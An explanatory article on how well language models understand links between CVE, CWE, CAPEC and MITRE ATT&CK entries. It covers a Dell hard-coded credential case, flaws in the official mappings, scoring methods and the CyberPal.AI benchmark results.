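# Testing whether language models understand how attack patterns, weaknesses and attack techniques relate

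## What it means to know how attacks, weaknesses and techniques are connected

Security teams describe attacks using four public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual known vulnerabilities, each with its own number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) covers the kinds of software and hardware weakness that lead to vulnerabilities. CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) collects attack patterns, which are general ways of exploiting weaknesses. ATT&CK records the observed behaviour of attackers, arranged as tactics (their goals), techniques (their means) and sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique). The American non-profit MITRE publishes CWE, CAPEC and ATT&CK. Many entries have links to related entries in the same catalogue or a different one.

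Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text that includes much of this material. Security staff already use the models to assess vulnerabilities and summarise threat intelligence, as Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer note in *CyberCertBench* (2026). Most tests of the models' security knowledge use questions about single facts. Fewer test whether a model can connect one entry with another, or one event in an attack with the next.

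### One vulnerability, link by link

On 17 February 2026, Dell published CVE-2026-22769, a flaw in its product RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines. According to its record in the public GCVE database (2026), versions before 6.0.3.1 HF1 contain a hard-coded credential, and a remote attacker who knows the credential can gain lasting control of the underlying operating system. Dell rated the flaw's severity 10.0, the maximum. A day later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

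Dell and the US standards institute NIST both assign the flaw to CWE-798, Use of Hard-coded Credentials. MITRE's *CWE-798* describes a variant that closely fits the case, in which the product comes with a default administration account that has the same password in every installation, and administrators usually cannot change the password without patching the product. MITRE also advises anyone who labels a vulnerability with CWE-798 to consider two narrower entries, CWE-259 for passwords and CWE-321 for cryptographic keys. Dell's flaw involves a password, so CWE-259 is arguably the better label, but a benchmark that accepts only CWE-798 would mark it wrong.

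The next link is from the weakness to the attack patterns that exploit it. GCVE's *CWE 798*, a copy of the raw catalogue data, lists two, CAPEC-191 and CAPEC-70. The change log that MITRE published with CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026 shows no changes to these links since 2019. MITRE's *CAPEC-70*, "Try Common or Default Usernames and Passwords", describes an attacker who tries empty passwords, vendors' known defaults and a dictionary of common choices. This fits the Dell case well but not exactly, because MITRE gives many failed logins as the sign of this attack, and an attacker who already has the Dell password needs only one attempt.

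MITRE maps CAPEC-70 to the ATT&CK sub-technique T1078.001, Default Accounts. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* describes CAPEC as a catalogue for application security, focused on exploits against vulnerable systems, and ATT&CK as one for network defence, focused on the phases of an attacker's operation before and after the exploit. T1078.001 therefore covers any abuse of accounts that come with an operating system, an appliance or a cloud service, not just trying passwords.

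MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) offers two mitigations for this sub-technique: multi-factor authentication and a policy of changing default passwords immediately after installation. The password policy is poor advice for the Dell flaw, because owners usually cannot change a hard-coded password. Dell's remedy is an upgrade or a remediation script. Every link on the path is in the catalogues, yet the path ends at a measure that would not fix the flaw.

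The path still reflects a real connection, since Stuxnet, the worm that attacked industrial control systems, is an example of both the weakness and the sub-technique. GCVE lists the hard-coded password that Stuxnet exploited, CVE-2010-2772, as an example of CWE-798, and MITRE cites Stuxnet's use of a hard-coded database password as an example of T1078.001. But "default account" covers both passwords an owner neglected to change and passwords nobody could change, and the right defence depends on which it is.

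### What an analyst does with the chain

*From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo et al., 2026) describes how Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found the Dell flaw. The investigation started from several Dell appliances that were in contact with an attacker's control servers, not from a catalogue. One appliance's logs showed that, before the compromise, someone had used the username "admin" to send web requests to Tomcat Manager, a tool for installing web applications. The requests had installed a file containing a web shell, a page through which an attacker can run commands. The analysts then found a default password for "admin" in one of Tomcat Manager's configuration files, which explained how the requests could have succeeded. Anyone with the password could run commands on such an appliance with full privileges. The analysts also found a startup script that the attackers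 had altered to launch their backdoor at every boot, and saw that the attackers had replaced one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, with another, GRIMBOLT, in September 2025.

Threat investigation means working out from alerts, logs and reports what an attacker did and how the events connect. Once an analyst has matched a finding to the catalogues, they can use the weakness to look for other products in the network with the same kind of fault, and the sub-technique to get ideas about where to look next. For example, MITRE suggests checking for logins with default administrator credentials on routers, firewalls and switches.

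Analysts also need evidence from the incident, because the catalogues list only the tactics a technique can serve. MITRE lists several for T1078.001, including initial access and persistence. Ukhanov and colleagues established that the group used the Dell flaw to move between systems and keep its access, but they could not confirm how the attackers first entered the victims' networks. An analyst who wrote "initial access" in the incident report because the catalogue lists it would have been guessing.

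### The catalogues as a graph

The entries and links form a graph, with entries as nodes and links as edges. Each link followed from the entity in the question to the answer is a hop, so the route from CVE-2026-22769 to a mitigation takes four hops. The route also branches. CWE-798 leads to two attack patterns, and in the other direction, CAPEC-70 is linked to seven weaknesses, according to *CAPEC Details* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre.

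*Linking Threat Tactics, Techniques, and Patterns with Defensive Weaknesses* (2020) introduced BRON, a graph that joins the catalogues. Its most convenient feature is that users can follow every link in both directions. In the original sources, many links go only one way. For example, a CVE record lists its weakness, but the CWE-798 page lists only a hand-picked selection of vulnerabilities, so finding them all means searching the CVE records one by one. In BRON, a single query finds them all, and a user can trace a path from a tactic such as persistence down to the products an attacker could target, or back up.

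BRON has since grown to hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges, according to Levi, Alluouche and colleagues (2024) in *CyberPal.AI*. They judged it impractical to feed the whole graph to a language model and expect the model to learn every relation, so they set out to teach models to reason about whether and how two entries are related. A graph like this is also easy to turn into test questions, because each edge provides both a question and its answer. However, the official links contain errors and gaps, so some answers may be wrong or incomplete.

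### Recall questions and relational questions

The question "What typical severity does MITRE give CAPEC-70?" tests recall, because a model has to remember one stated fact, "High", to answer it. The question "Which ATT&CK sub-technique does CAPEC-70 correspond to?" is relational, because its answer depends on how two entries are connected.

The distinction is less clear than it seems, because the CAPEC-70 page gives both the severity and, a few paragraphs below it, the mapping to T1078.001. A model that has memorised the page can recall either answer. Someone who had never seen the page could still work out the mapping if they knew what the two entries describe, because logging in with a vendor's default password is an abuse of a default account. They could only estimate the severity, which is a rating that MITRE's editors chose.

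Some links depend on this kind of reasoning more than others. CIRCL shows seven weaknesses for CAPEC-70, including CWE-654, Reliance on a Single Factor in a Security Decision. The names of the two entries have almost no words in common, but the link makes sense once one knows that the attack works only where a password is all a user needs to log in, which MITRE lists as a prerequisite. By contrast, "Default Usernames and Passwords" and "Default Accounts" share the word "default", so a model could pair them without understanding either.

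Levi and colleagues observe that the well-known public security benchmarks mainly test general knowledge. Those tests leave little room to measure further improvement. Keppler and colleagues found that leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached or approached perfect scores on two general multiple-choice security tests, MMLU Computer Security and CyberMetric80. Models have improved considerably since then.

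### The forms a relational question can take

The Dell case includes an example of each common form. The chance score is the average a model would get by guessing blindly.

| Form | Example | Chance score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a link holds | Is CWE-798 linked to CAPEC-70? | 50% |
| Naming the other end | Which ATT&CK sub-technique corresponds to CAPEC-70? | 25% with four options |
| Following several hops | Which ATT&CK mitigations lie at the end of the path from CVE-2026-22769 through CAPEC-70? | 25% with four options |
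| Listing every match | Which weaknesses are linked to CAPEC-70? | No fixed value |
| Ordering events | Which came first: the web shell, the "admin" requests or GRIMBOLT? Give the full order. | 17% for three events |
| Connecting evidence in logs | How did the attacker get a web shell onto the appliance? | No fixed value |

The 50% baseline for yes-or-no questions is reliable only when half the correct answers are "yes". If 70% are, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%.

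The other end of a connection is much harder to guess when no options are given. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current release of Enterprise ATT&CK, version 20, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. A random pick from those 706 entries would be right about 0.14% of the time.

Small errors compound in questions with several hops. A model that gets each hop right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes a four-hop path about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). Multiple-choice scores can hide this, because a model may skip the path and pick the option that sounds most like the question. How well this shortcut works depends on the distractors (the wrong options). For example, "password policies" stands out in a question about passwords unless the other options are plausible too.

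In ordering questions, the chance of guessing correctly falls quickly as the number of events grows. Three events have six possible orders and four have twenty-four, so a random guess at the order of four events is right about 4% of the time. Unlike all the other questions, those about evidence in logs have answers that come from one victim's records, so a model cannot have memorised the answer unless someone has published the case.

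### Scoring the answers

Raw scores from different forms are not comparable, since 60% on yes-or-no questions is close to guessing and 60% with four options is not. The usual correction for guessing is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that scores 70% on four-option questions has a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. On yes-or-no questions, the same 70% gives (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. The formula assumes that the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, so its raw score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance. Solving for *k* gives the corrected score.

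Models seldom guess completely at random. A model that never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options will score 50% on average, and the corrected score will imply that it knows a third of the answers. Its partial knowledge may be useful, but it still doesn't know the link being tested.

Questions that call for a list need other measures. Suppose the answer key has four techniques, and a model lists three, of which two are right. Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct, here 2/3 or about 67%. Recall, which in this sense has nothing to do with recall questions, is the share of the expected items that the model found, here 2/4 or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

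F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × (1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7, or about 57%

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 by listing every possible answer. Listing all 706 Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques would give it a recall of 100%, a precision of 0.6% and an F1 of about 1%.

Some benchmarks are stricter. Keppler and colleagues count a response as correct only if it contains all the right options and no wrong ones, so the answer with two of the four techniques scores zero. The same model can seem half competent under one rule and incompetent under another, so a score on list questions means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

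### Memory and lookup

In a closed-book test, the model answers using only the question and what it learned in training. In a test with retrieval, a search system fetches catalogue entries or documents and gives them to the model with the question.

The two conditions can turn one question, such as which weakness lies behind CVE-2026-22769, into quite different tasks. A model whose training data ends before February 2026 has not seen that number, so a closed-book question that gives only the number measures little beyond the age of the training data. If the question includes Dell's description, the model can infer the answer, but the description's phrase "hardcoded credential vulnerability" is nearly the name of CWE-798. If a search system supplies the full record, the model only has to copy the label CWE-798 from it.

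Retrieval helps less with longer paths. The CVE record doesn't mention CAPEC-70 or T1078.001, so a model that starts from the record has to recognise which entry it needs next, fetch it, and choose between branches. This is closer to how an analyst works, with the catalogues open and no reason to recite them. Retrieval also doesn't solve the hardest part of the Dell example. Even with every entry on the path available, a model asked for a defence still has to notice that the administrator usually cannot make the recommended password change.

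## The official links between attack patterns and techniques

Benchmarks that test relations between catalogue entries mostly take their answer keys from the catalogues' own links. For example, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 261 questions for *CTIConnect* in which a model is given a CAPEC attack pattern and must name the matching ATT&CK technique. They consider the key's factual reliability "inherently guaranteed" because the answers come from official sources. Experts made the links, but MITRE last revised them in January 2023, and most attack patterns have none.

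### Coverage and age

MITRE maintains two catalogues, CAPEC and ATT&CK, because they serve different purposes. It recommends CAPEC for modelling threats to applications, training developers and penetration testing. It recommends ATT&CK for comparing network defences, hunting for new threats and imitating known attackers in exercises. The catalogues cross-reference each other only "when appropriate", so an attack pattern may have no counterpart in ATT&CK.

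In the raw CAPEC data, an attack pattern's record has a section for mappings to other classification schemes, where a link to ATT&CK is an entry labelled "ATTACK". MITRE's *ATT&CK Related Patterns* lists every pattern with such an entry, 177 out of 559 (32%). The other 382 have no link, including SQL injection (CAPEC-66) and path traversal (CAPEC-126), two of the best-known attacks on web applications.

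These figures are for CAPEC 3.9, still the latest version on MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9*. MITRE released it on 24 January 2023, with links updated to match ATT&CK 12.0 (*News & Events*, 2023). ATT&CK has had eight major releases since then, most recently version 20 on 13 October 2026. *From Attack Descriptions to Vulnerabilities* (Othman, Rimawi and colleagues, 2025) counted 625 techniques and sub-techniques in version 14, and there are now 706. At least 81 of today's entries are therefore newer than any CAPEC link.

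Cheng and colleagues report more than 500 official CAPEC–ATT&CK links, but that figure looks more like a count of attack patterns, for which they use the same number elsewhere in the paper. MITRE lists 177 patterns with links. Each can have several, so a total above 500 could be right, but it would require an average of more than 2.8 links per pattern. *Towards automation of threat modeling based on a semantic model* (2021) found only 204 distinct links, though that number may have grown since. If each of Cheng and colleagues' 261 questions starts from one of the 177 linked patterns in the current release, at least 84 questions reuse a pattern from another question.

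In the 2021 count, ATT&CK recorded 157 links and CAPEC recorded 148. Only 101 of the 204 distinct links appeared in both catalogues. A benchmark built from CAPEC's records alone would have missed 27% of the official links. The links between CAPEC and CWE were much more consistent, with 1,111 of 1,187 recorded on both sides.

### A clean match and a poor one

MITRE sorts attack patterns into three levels of detail. A "meta" pattern is abstract, a "standard" pattern describes a specific method, and a "detailed" pattern usually describes a method aimed at a particular technology. ATT&CK has only techniques and sub-techniques, so its levels often don't match those of the attack patterns.

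MITRE links the detailed attack pattern CAPEC-38, "Leveraging/Manipulating Configuration File Search Paths", to the sub-technique T1574.007, "Path Interception by PATH Environment Variable". In CAPEC-38, an attacker tampers with the places where a program looks for files, so that it loads a malicious one. In T1574.007, the attacker puts a malicious program in a folder that the operating system searches before the legitimate program's folder. Both entries describe the same trick, although the attack pattern covers search paths in general and the sub-technique covers only PATH.

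CAPEC-21, "Exploitation of Trusted Identifiers", is a poorer match. It is a meta pattern, and *Security Taxonomy Hierarchy* (2026), which reproduces CAPEC's text, shows links from it to three techniques: Access Token Manipulation, Steal Application Access Token and Steal Web Session Cookie. Each technique covers only one kind of identifier or one step in abusing it. A question that asks for "the" corresponding technique therefore has three official answers, and a grader whose answer key lists only one would mark the other two wrong.

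Cross-site request forgery (CAPEC-62) is one of the narrower patterns under CAPEC-21. The attacker gets a user to click a link that sends an unwanted request to a site where the user is logged in. The user's own browser sends the session cookie with the request, so the attacker doesn't need to steal it. CAPEC-62 has no ATT&CK link of its own. A benchmark developer who filled the gap by copying CAPEC-21's links would mark "Steal Web Session Cookie" as a correct answer for CAPEC-62, even though the attack doesn't involve stealing a cookie.

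Some links are sound even though they look wrong. *CVE-TTP KG* (2026) uses one such link, between CAPEC-57, "Utilizing REST's Trust in the System Resource to Obtain Sensitive Data", and T1040, Network Sniffing. The two are related because the attacker listens to a web service's traffic at a point where the encryption has already ended.

### What a missing link means

Two entries may have no link because MITRE's editors found no relation between them, never compared them, or recorded the relation at a broader or narrower level. CAPEC 3.9 includes reasons for some missing links between attack patterns and weaknesses. For example, social engineering patterns have no CWE link because CWE doesn't cover social engineering in the way CAPEC does. But missing links between attack patterns and techniques are usually unexplained.

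A missing link between an attack pattern and a technique can be misleading. CAPEC-66, SQL Injection, has no link to any ATT&CK technique, yet an attacker who uses SQL injection to break into a public website is using T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application.

Researchers have found similar gaps in the links between techniques and vulnerabilities. In *Cybersecurity Defenses*, Othman, Rossi and Russo (2024) built a tool that compares the text of ATT&CK techniques with descriptions of vulnerabilities. For T1003, OS Credential Dumping, the tool picked out 37 vulnerabilities, 22 of which MITRE's catalogues did not link to the technique. The researchers had not yet confirmed how many of the tool's extra links were right. In the 2025 study, Othman, Rimawi and colleagues checked the results by hand and reported 275 valid links missing from the catalogues.

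These gaps matter most for yes-or-no questions, which need unrelated pairs as well as related ones. The easiest way to get unrelated pairs is to draw an attack pattern and a technique at random and check that no official link exists. There are 559 × 706, or about 395,000, possible pairs. Even if the true number of related pairs were ten times the 204 links found in 2021, only about one random pair in 200 would be wrongly labelled unrelated.

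Most random pairs are therefore correctly labelled as unrelated, but they are also easy. Few models would connect BlueSmacking, an attack on Bluetooth devices, with stealing a web session cookie. A harder test needs unrelated entries that resemble each other, but these are the pairs most likely to have a real relation that was never recorded. If such a test labelled SQL injection and T1190 as unrelated, a model that understood them better would be more likely to be marked wrong.

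Random pairs also let a model answer some questions correctly without considering the technique. About 68% of attack patterns have no link to any technique, so the correct answer to every question about them is "no". A model could answer all of these correctly just by having learned which patterns have links.

### Following the chain from a vulnerability

Some researchers follow the links from CVE through CWE and CAPEC to ATT&CK and treat the techniques they reach as the correct answers. The results depend heavily on how they build the chain. *Current Challenges of Cyber Threat and Vulnerability Identification Using Public Enumerations* (2022) found that more than 73% of vulnerabilities reached no technique. By contrast, *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined CVE2CAPEC, an open database that automates the chain, and found at least one technique for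 88.3% of the 39,156 vulnerabilities in the database's 2024 file.

The higher coverage came with many wrong labels. Half of the vulnerabilities that had any technique had eight or more, and 19% of all vulnerabilities in the file had at least twenty. The most common label was T1574.007 (PATH interception), the sub-technique from the clean match above. It appeared on 53% of the labelled vulnerabilities, but it isn't plausibly relevant to that many of them. T1574.006 and T1562.003 were almost as common. All three can involve changing environment variables, so the labels probably come from a single attack pattern, CAPEC-13, "Subverting Environment Variable Values".

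Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced the links from CVE-2024-21732, a cross-site scripting flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. Its weakness, CWE-79, led to 48 attack patterns, and through them to the techniques T1574.007 and T1027 (Obfuscated Files or Information), which are both unrelated to the flaw.

Every link in such a chain can be reasonable and the conclusion still wrong. A link between a weakness and an attack pattern means that the attack can exploit *some* flaws of that kind, and a link between an attack pattern and a technique means that *some* uses of the pattern involve the technique. A particular flaw with the weakness may therefore have no connection to the technique. It is fair to test models on which entries lie at the end of the official path, but the answer describes the catalogues and may be false of a particular vulnerability.

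*CVE-TTP KG* nevertheless uses the chain to produce "ground-truth" labels for training a classifier. The chain linked 178,233 of 276,289 vulnerabilities (65%) to techniques, but to only 95 different ones. The paper describes the public mappings as sparse and incomplete.

### From vulnerabilities to weaknesses

The first link in the chain, from CVE to CWE, has better coverage but leaves more room for judgement. The organisation that reports a vulnerability can assign a weakness to it, and so can the staff of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. In the Dell case, both chose CWE-798. When they disagree, a benchmark developer has to choose which label to treat as correct. Suppose a vendor and the NVD agreed on 80% of records. A model that always gave the vendor's label would score 80% against the NVD's labels, even if the vendor, which can inspect its own source code, was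 right every time.

A vulnerability can also have more than one weakness. In *Construction and Natural Language Querying of a Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph*, Ben Brahim, El Mortaji and colleagues (2026) link each vulnerability in their graph of NVD data to one or more CWE entries. Anyone building a benchmark with exactly one answer per question has to drop these cases, choose one label for each or accept several.

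Sometimes the description doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. Cheng and colleagues mention CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write, and CWE-125, Out-of-bounds Read, as an easily confused pair. If a reader learns from a CVE record only that a malformed file crashes a program, they can't tell whether the program wrote or read beyond the end of a memory buffer. A model that picks the right label has guessed, remembered the record or relied on which weakness is more common.

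CWE is also a hierarchy, so a broad entry and a narrower one beneath it can both reasonably describe the same flaw, as CWE-798 and CWE-259 do for the Dell flaw. The choice of entry affects every later step. *ICAR, a categorical framework to connect vulnerability, threat and asset managements* (2023) discusses a vulnerability that fits CAPEC-125, Flooding, in which an attacker overwhelms a system with requests. The vulnerability's record includes the broad weakness CWE-20, Improper Input Validation, but CWE-20 has no link to CAPEC-125. Anyone who follows the links from CWE-20 will therefore miss the right attack pattern, even if they understand the flaw well.

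### How a revision can make a correct answer wrong

In MITRE's release notes, a "revoked" ATT&CK entry is one that another entry has replaced, and a "deprecated" entry is one that MITRE has retired without a replacement. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy combined two sets of expert labels based on different ATT&CK versions, they found that one behaviour could appear under two numbers, such as the revoked T1562 (Impair Defenses) and its successor.

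Suppose a benchmark asks which technique describes an attacker switching off a victim's antivirus software, and its answer key, written before the revision, lists T1562. The benchmark would mark a model wrong for giving the current number and an older model right for giving the obsolete one. It would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order on this question, even though both identified the attack correctly.

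Bonhomme and Dulaunoy solved this by using MITRE's records of replacements to convert every number to a single version. The method can't help with deprecated entries, which have no successor, and it doesn't settle every change to the tactics. In ATT&CK 19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. "Defense Evasion" was a correct answer until then, and a developer who wants to update it has to check which of the new tactics each technique belongs to. MITRE can also restore retired entries, as it did in version 20 with a technique for mobile devices that was last in the catalogue in version 11.

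An entry can also change while keeping the same number. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *best defense is a security capability mapped to attack* (2024) counted 107 new techniques and 480 modified ones between versions 9 and 16, just over three years. Some modifications are minor, but a link made to an old definition may not fit the new one.

### Why official links are still useful

The official links are public, so anyone can check a disputed answer by downloading the attack patterns in machine-readable form from MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9*. MITRE also publishes the changes between releases, so others can trace a benchmark's errors if its developer states which version it uses. Because specialists chose the links, a recorded link is fairly good evidence that two entries are related, though the absence of a link is poor evidence that they aren't.

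Better answer keys exist, but they are small. Analysts at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense have mapped vulnerabilities directly to techniques by hand. They record separately the technique used to exploit the flaw, its immediate impact and any further impact this makes possible, so each label has a clearer meaning than a bare link. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy combined two of these collections, but the result covered only 1,207 vulnerabilities. For industrial control systems, which have their own branch of ATT&CK, *Cyber Knowledge Completion Using Large Language Models* (2024) reported that no labelled answer key linked attack patterns to techniques.

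Language models have not yet filled the gap. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used a language model to label more vulnerabilities, but its agreement with the experts was only about 0.39, where 1 would mean identical labels. Adding between 100 and 984 of these vulnerabilities to the training data did not reliably improve their classifier, and adding 984 made it worse at recognising rare techniques.

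## CyberPal.AI and the test of whether two entries are related

Levi and colleagues at IBM Research used the catalogues' links both as training material and as answer keys for tests. In 2024 they introduced SecKnowledge, a collection of about 400,000 security questions and answers, and CyberPal.AI, a family of models they made by fine-tuning existing models, or training them further, on that collection. They also introduced SecKnowledge-Eval, a suite of 15 tests. Seven were existing public tests, and the researchers built the other eight, partly to test relations such as the one between an attack pattern and a technique. They published the work at the AAAI conference in 2025.

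### Turning the graph into training examples

BRON, the graph that joins the catalogues, was the largest source of training examples. It supplied 62,227 of the 152,874 that the researchers made in the first stage of their work. They processed it in four steps:

1. They collected paths. They took every direct link between entries of different types, such as a tactic and a technique. For types with no direct link, such as tactics and vulnerabilities, they used random walks, which start at one entry and repeatedly follow a link chosen at random. They built up to 5,000 such paths for each pair of types.
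2. They gave the descriptions of two directly linked entries to a "teacher" model, whose output serves as training text for other models, and had it explain the connection. They also added unrelated pairs, so that the model in training would have to decide from the descriptions whether a link exists.
3. For longer paths, the teacher explained each link, and the researchers joined the explanations into one chain of reasoning.
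4. They combined several paths into harder questions, such as which attack patterns exploit a weakness and how to detect them.

A long random walk visits each entry in proportion to its number of links, so an entry with 50 links appears ten times as often as one with five. Short walks follow this rule only roughly, but they still favour well-connected entries, and these entries can produce bad paths. For example, a teacher could sensibly explain every link on the path from the cross-site scripting flaw CVE-2024-21732 to PATH interception, and a model trained on those explanations would learn a false conclusion.

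### Choosing between two explanations

The task that tests relations most directly is Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI) Relationship Prediction. The model receives two entries, such as a vulnerability and a weakness, with one explanation of why they are related and another of why they are not. It has to pick the correct explanation.

Here is an invented example for CWE-798 (hard-coded credentials) and CAPEC-70 (trying default passwords). One explanation might be that an attacker who tries known default passwords can exploit a password the developer built into the product. The other might be that the weakness concerns the developer's code, while the attack concerns passwords that users choose. The two entries are officially linked, so the first explanation is correct.

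Fine-tuning raised the scores from not much better than guessing to almost perfect:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.44% | 97.81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.76% | 97.81% |
| Phi-3-medium | 63.75% | 96.27% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 778 questions. On a test of that length, a model that guesses will score between about 46.5% and 53.5% in 95% of attempts, so Mistral's score before fine-tuning is indistinguishable from guessing. After fine-tuning, it got about 17 questions wrong. Its score corrected for guessing rose from 5% to 96%.

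Mistral's low score before fine-tuning may have come from the test's format, even if it had learned many of the relations. Before fine-tuning, the same model could match a description to the right ATT&CK entry 73% of the time with four options, so it had already learned a fair amount about the catalogues. If half the pairs are related, a model that always picks the "related" explanation will score 50% however much it has learned, and fine-tuning could correct that bias and raise the score without teaching the model any new links.

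Levi and colleagues published one accuracy figure for all pairs, not the separate scores for related and unrelated pairs that would settle this. They also did not break the results down by type of entry, so we can't tell from the 97.81% how well the model judges links between attack patterns and techniques.

### Could the explanations give the answer away?

In every question, one of the two explanations argues for something false. Unless they stated otherwise, the researchers generated data with Mistral AI's models Mixtral and Mistral-Large-Instruct, so these models probably wrote the explanations too. A model defending a false claim may write more vaguely, hedge more or rely on far-fetched arguments. Another model could then answer correctly by picking the more natural explanation, without knowing whether the entries are related.

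Some evidence suggests that such cues exist. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied 30,300 explanations that language models gave for how they had labelled teachers' remarks in class. Using only which words each explanation contained, a simple classifier predicted whether the label was right with an F1 of 0.83. Faulty explanations were five times as likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could".

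Hedging alone would not explain scores near 98%. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Suppose the false and true explanations in the IBM test contained hedges at those rates. A model that always chose the explanation without a hedge, and guessed when both or neither had one, would be right about 57% of the time.

The content of the explanations could provide them. According to *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025), models' explanations of wrong predictions contain more of the evidence for a different answer. A teacher explaining why two unrelated entries are related might likewise include details that undermine its case. Noticing such details takes some reasoning but may not require knowledge of the catalogues.

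All this evidence comes from models that made unintended mistakes, and a model asked to argue for a false claim may leave different traces. The low scores before fine-tuning also suggest that any cue was not obvious, but a model can learn a cue in training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the answer options from a ten-option test, MMLU-Pro, without the questions. It scored 23% when they only asked it to choose and 41% after they fine-tuned it on such options, compared with 10% for guessing. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question like the IBM test, the fine-tuned model scored 83% without seeing the questions.

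CyberPal.AI's training could easily have taught the models such a cue, because it included tens of thousands of examples built from BRON with a teacher's explanations. The models would do well on the test if they learned to recognise either true relations or the way the teacher defends them.

### What splitting the documents rules out

Levi and colleagues divided the source documents into a training set and a test set before writing any questions, so that no test document would be used in fine-tuning. If the division was clean, the models cannot have scored well by memorising the test questions or their source documents during fine-tuning.

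The models could still have learned the links during training. The catalogues were public long before developers trained Mistral-7B or Llama-3, so the original training data probably included them. Most official links between attack patterns and weaknesses also appear in both catalogues, so holding back one page doesn't necessarily hide the link. If the CWE-798 page is in the test set but the CAPEC-70 page is in the training set, the model can learn the link from the CAPEC-70 page, which lists CWE-798 as a related weakness. To prevent this, the researchers would have had to hold back links as well as documents, but they describe splitting only documents.

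Another task in the suite suggests that the models did remember some catalogue text. The models summarised MITRE's extended description of a weakness, and the researchers compared each summary with MITRE's short description. On ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in pairs of consecutive words, Mistral's score rose from 8.16 to 51.79 after fine-tuning. MITRE's short descriptions follow a house style, which would account for part of the overlap, but the score is high if the model had never seen them. Fine-tuning may have helped the model recall descriptions from its original training. The model may also have seen them through BRON, whose nodes contain the text of each entry word for word, according to *Linking Threat Tactics, Techniques, and Patterns with Defensive Weaknesses*.

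The split also does not remove cues that the explanations may contain. If the same teacher wrote the explanations for both sets, the same patterns would appear in both.

### Gains on a public test

CTI-RCM, one of the seven public tests in the suite, also depends on a relation. The model reads the description of a vulnerability and names the weakness behind it. It has no explanations to compare and no short list of options, so cues in the teacher's writing can't help it.

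Here too Levi and colleagues found clear gains, although they were much smaller:

| Model | CTI-RCM before | CTI-RCM after | Gain | Gain on relationship prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.85% | 58.20% | 12 points | 45 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.45% | 60.65% | 19 points | 38 points |
| Phi-3-medium | 30.68% | 53.00% | 22 points | 33 points |

This is better evidence that the training taught the models something about how vulnerabilities and weaknesses connect. It isn't conclusive, because the training data included 8,447 examples made from CVE records, and some of those records may describe the same vulnerabilities as the test. Mistral also improved most on relationship prediction and least on CTI-RCM, while Phi did the reverse. If both gains came from the same new understanding, we would expect the model that improved most on one test to improve most on the other, though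 three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Part of the difference in scores arises because naming a weakness is harder than judging a pair. Suppose a model that judges 97.8% of pairs correctly is used to find the right weakness among 100 candidates. It will probably accept the right one, but it will also accept about two of the 99 wrong ones (2.2% of 99) and then have to choose among them. An analyst looking for the weakness behind a new vulnerability faces this harder problem, so even a valid score of 98% on pairs would be less useful than it sounds.

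### Distractors chosen by another model

The suite's questions about ATT&CK give a piece of information about an entry, usually its description, and ask which of four entries it comes from. They mostly test whether a model recognizes single entries, not whether it understands how entries relate. They are interesting because of how the researchers made them harder without changing the question or the right answer.

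They started from a closed list of possible answers, such as the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had. For each of the 13 wrong tactics, they wrote a version of the question with only two options, the right tactic and the wrong one. They gave all 13 versions to a separate model, Phi-3-small, and measured how likely it was to choose the wrong option. The three wrong tactics it was most likely to choose became the distractors in the final question.

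The same procedure works for techniques but takes more effort because the list has hundreds of entries. For a question about Default Accounts, it would probably select neighbouring sub-techniques such as Local Accounts and Domain Accounts, whereas random selection might produce Network Sniffing.

| Model | Original options | Options chosen to mislead | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.24% | 59.57% | 13.7 points |
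| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 98.87% | 92.54% | 6.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.59% | 59.57% | 19.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.04% | 87.74% | 9.3 points |
| Phi-3-medium | 77.32% | 64.50% | 12.8 points |
| Phi-3-medium, fine-tuned | 96.76% | 89.57% | 7.2 points |

Corrected for guessing, Mistral's score before fine-tuning fell from 64% to 46%, so more than a quarter of it had come from rejecting implausible options rather than from knowledge. The fine-tuned version fell only from 98% to 90%, so most of its right answers did not depend on having implausible options to reject. Levi and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models as more than twice as robust as the originals. That fits the results for Mistral and Llama, but fine-tuning reduced Phi's drop by less than half.

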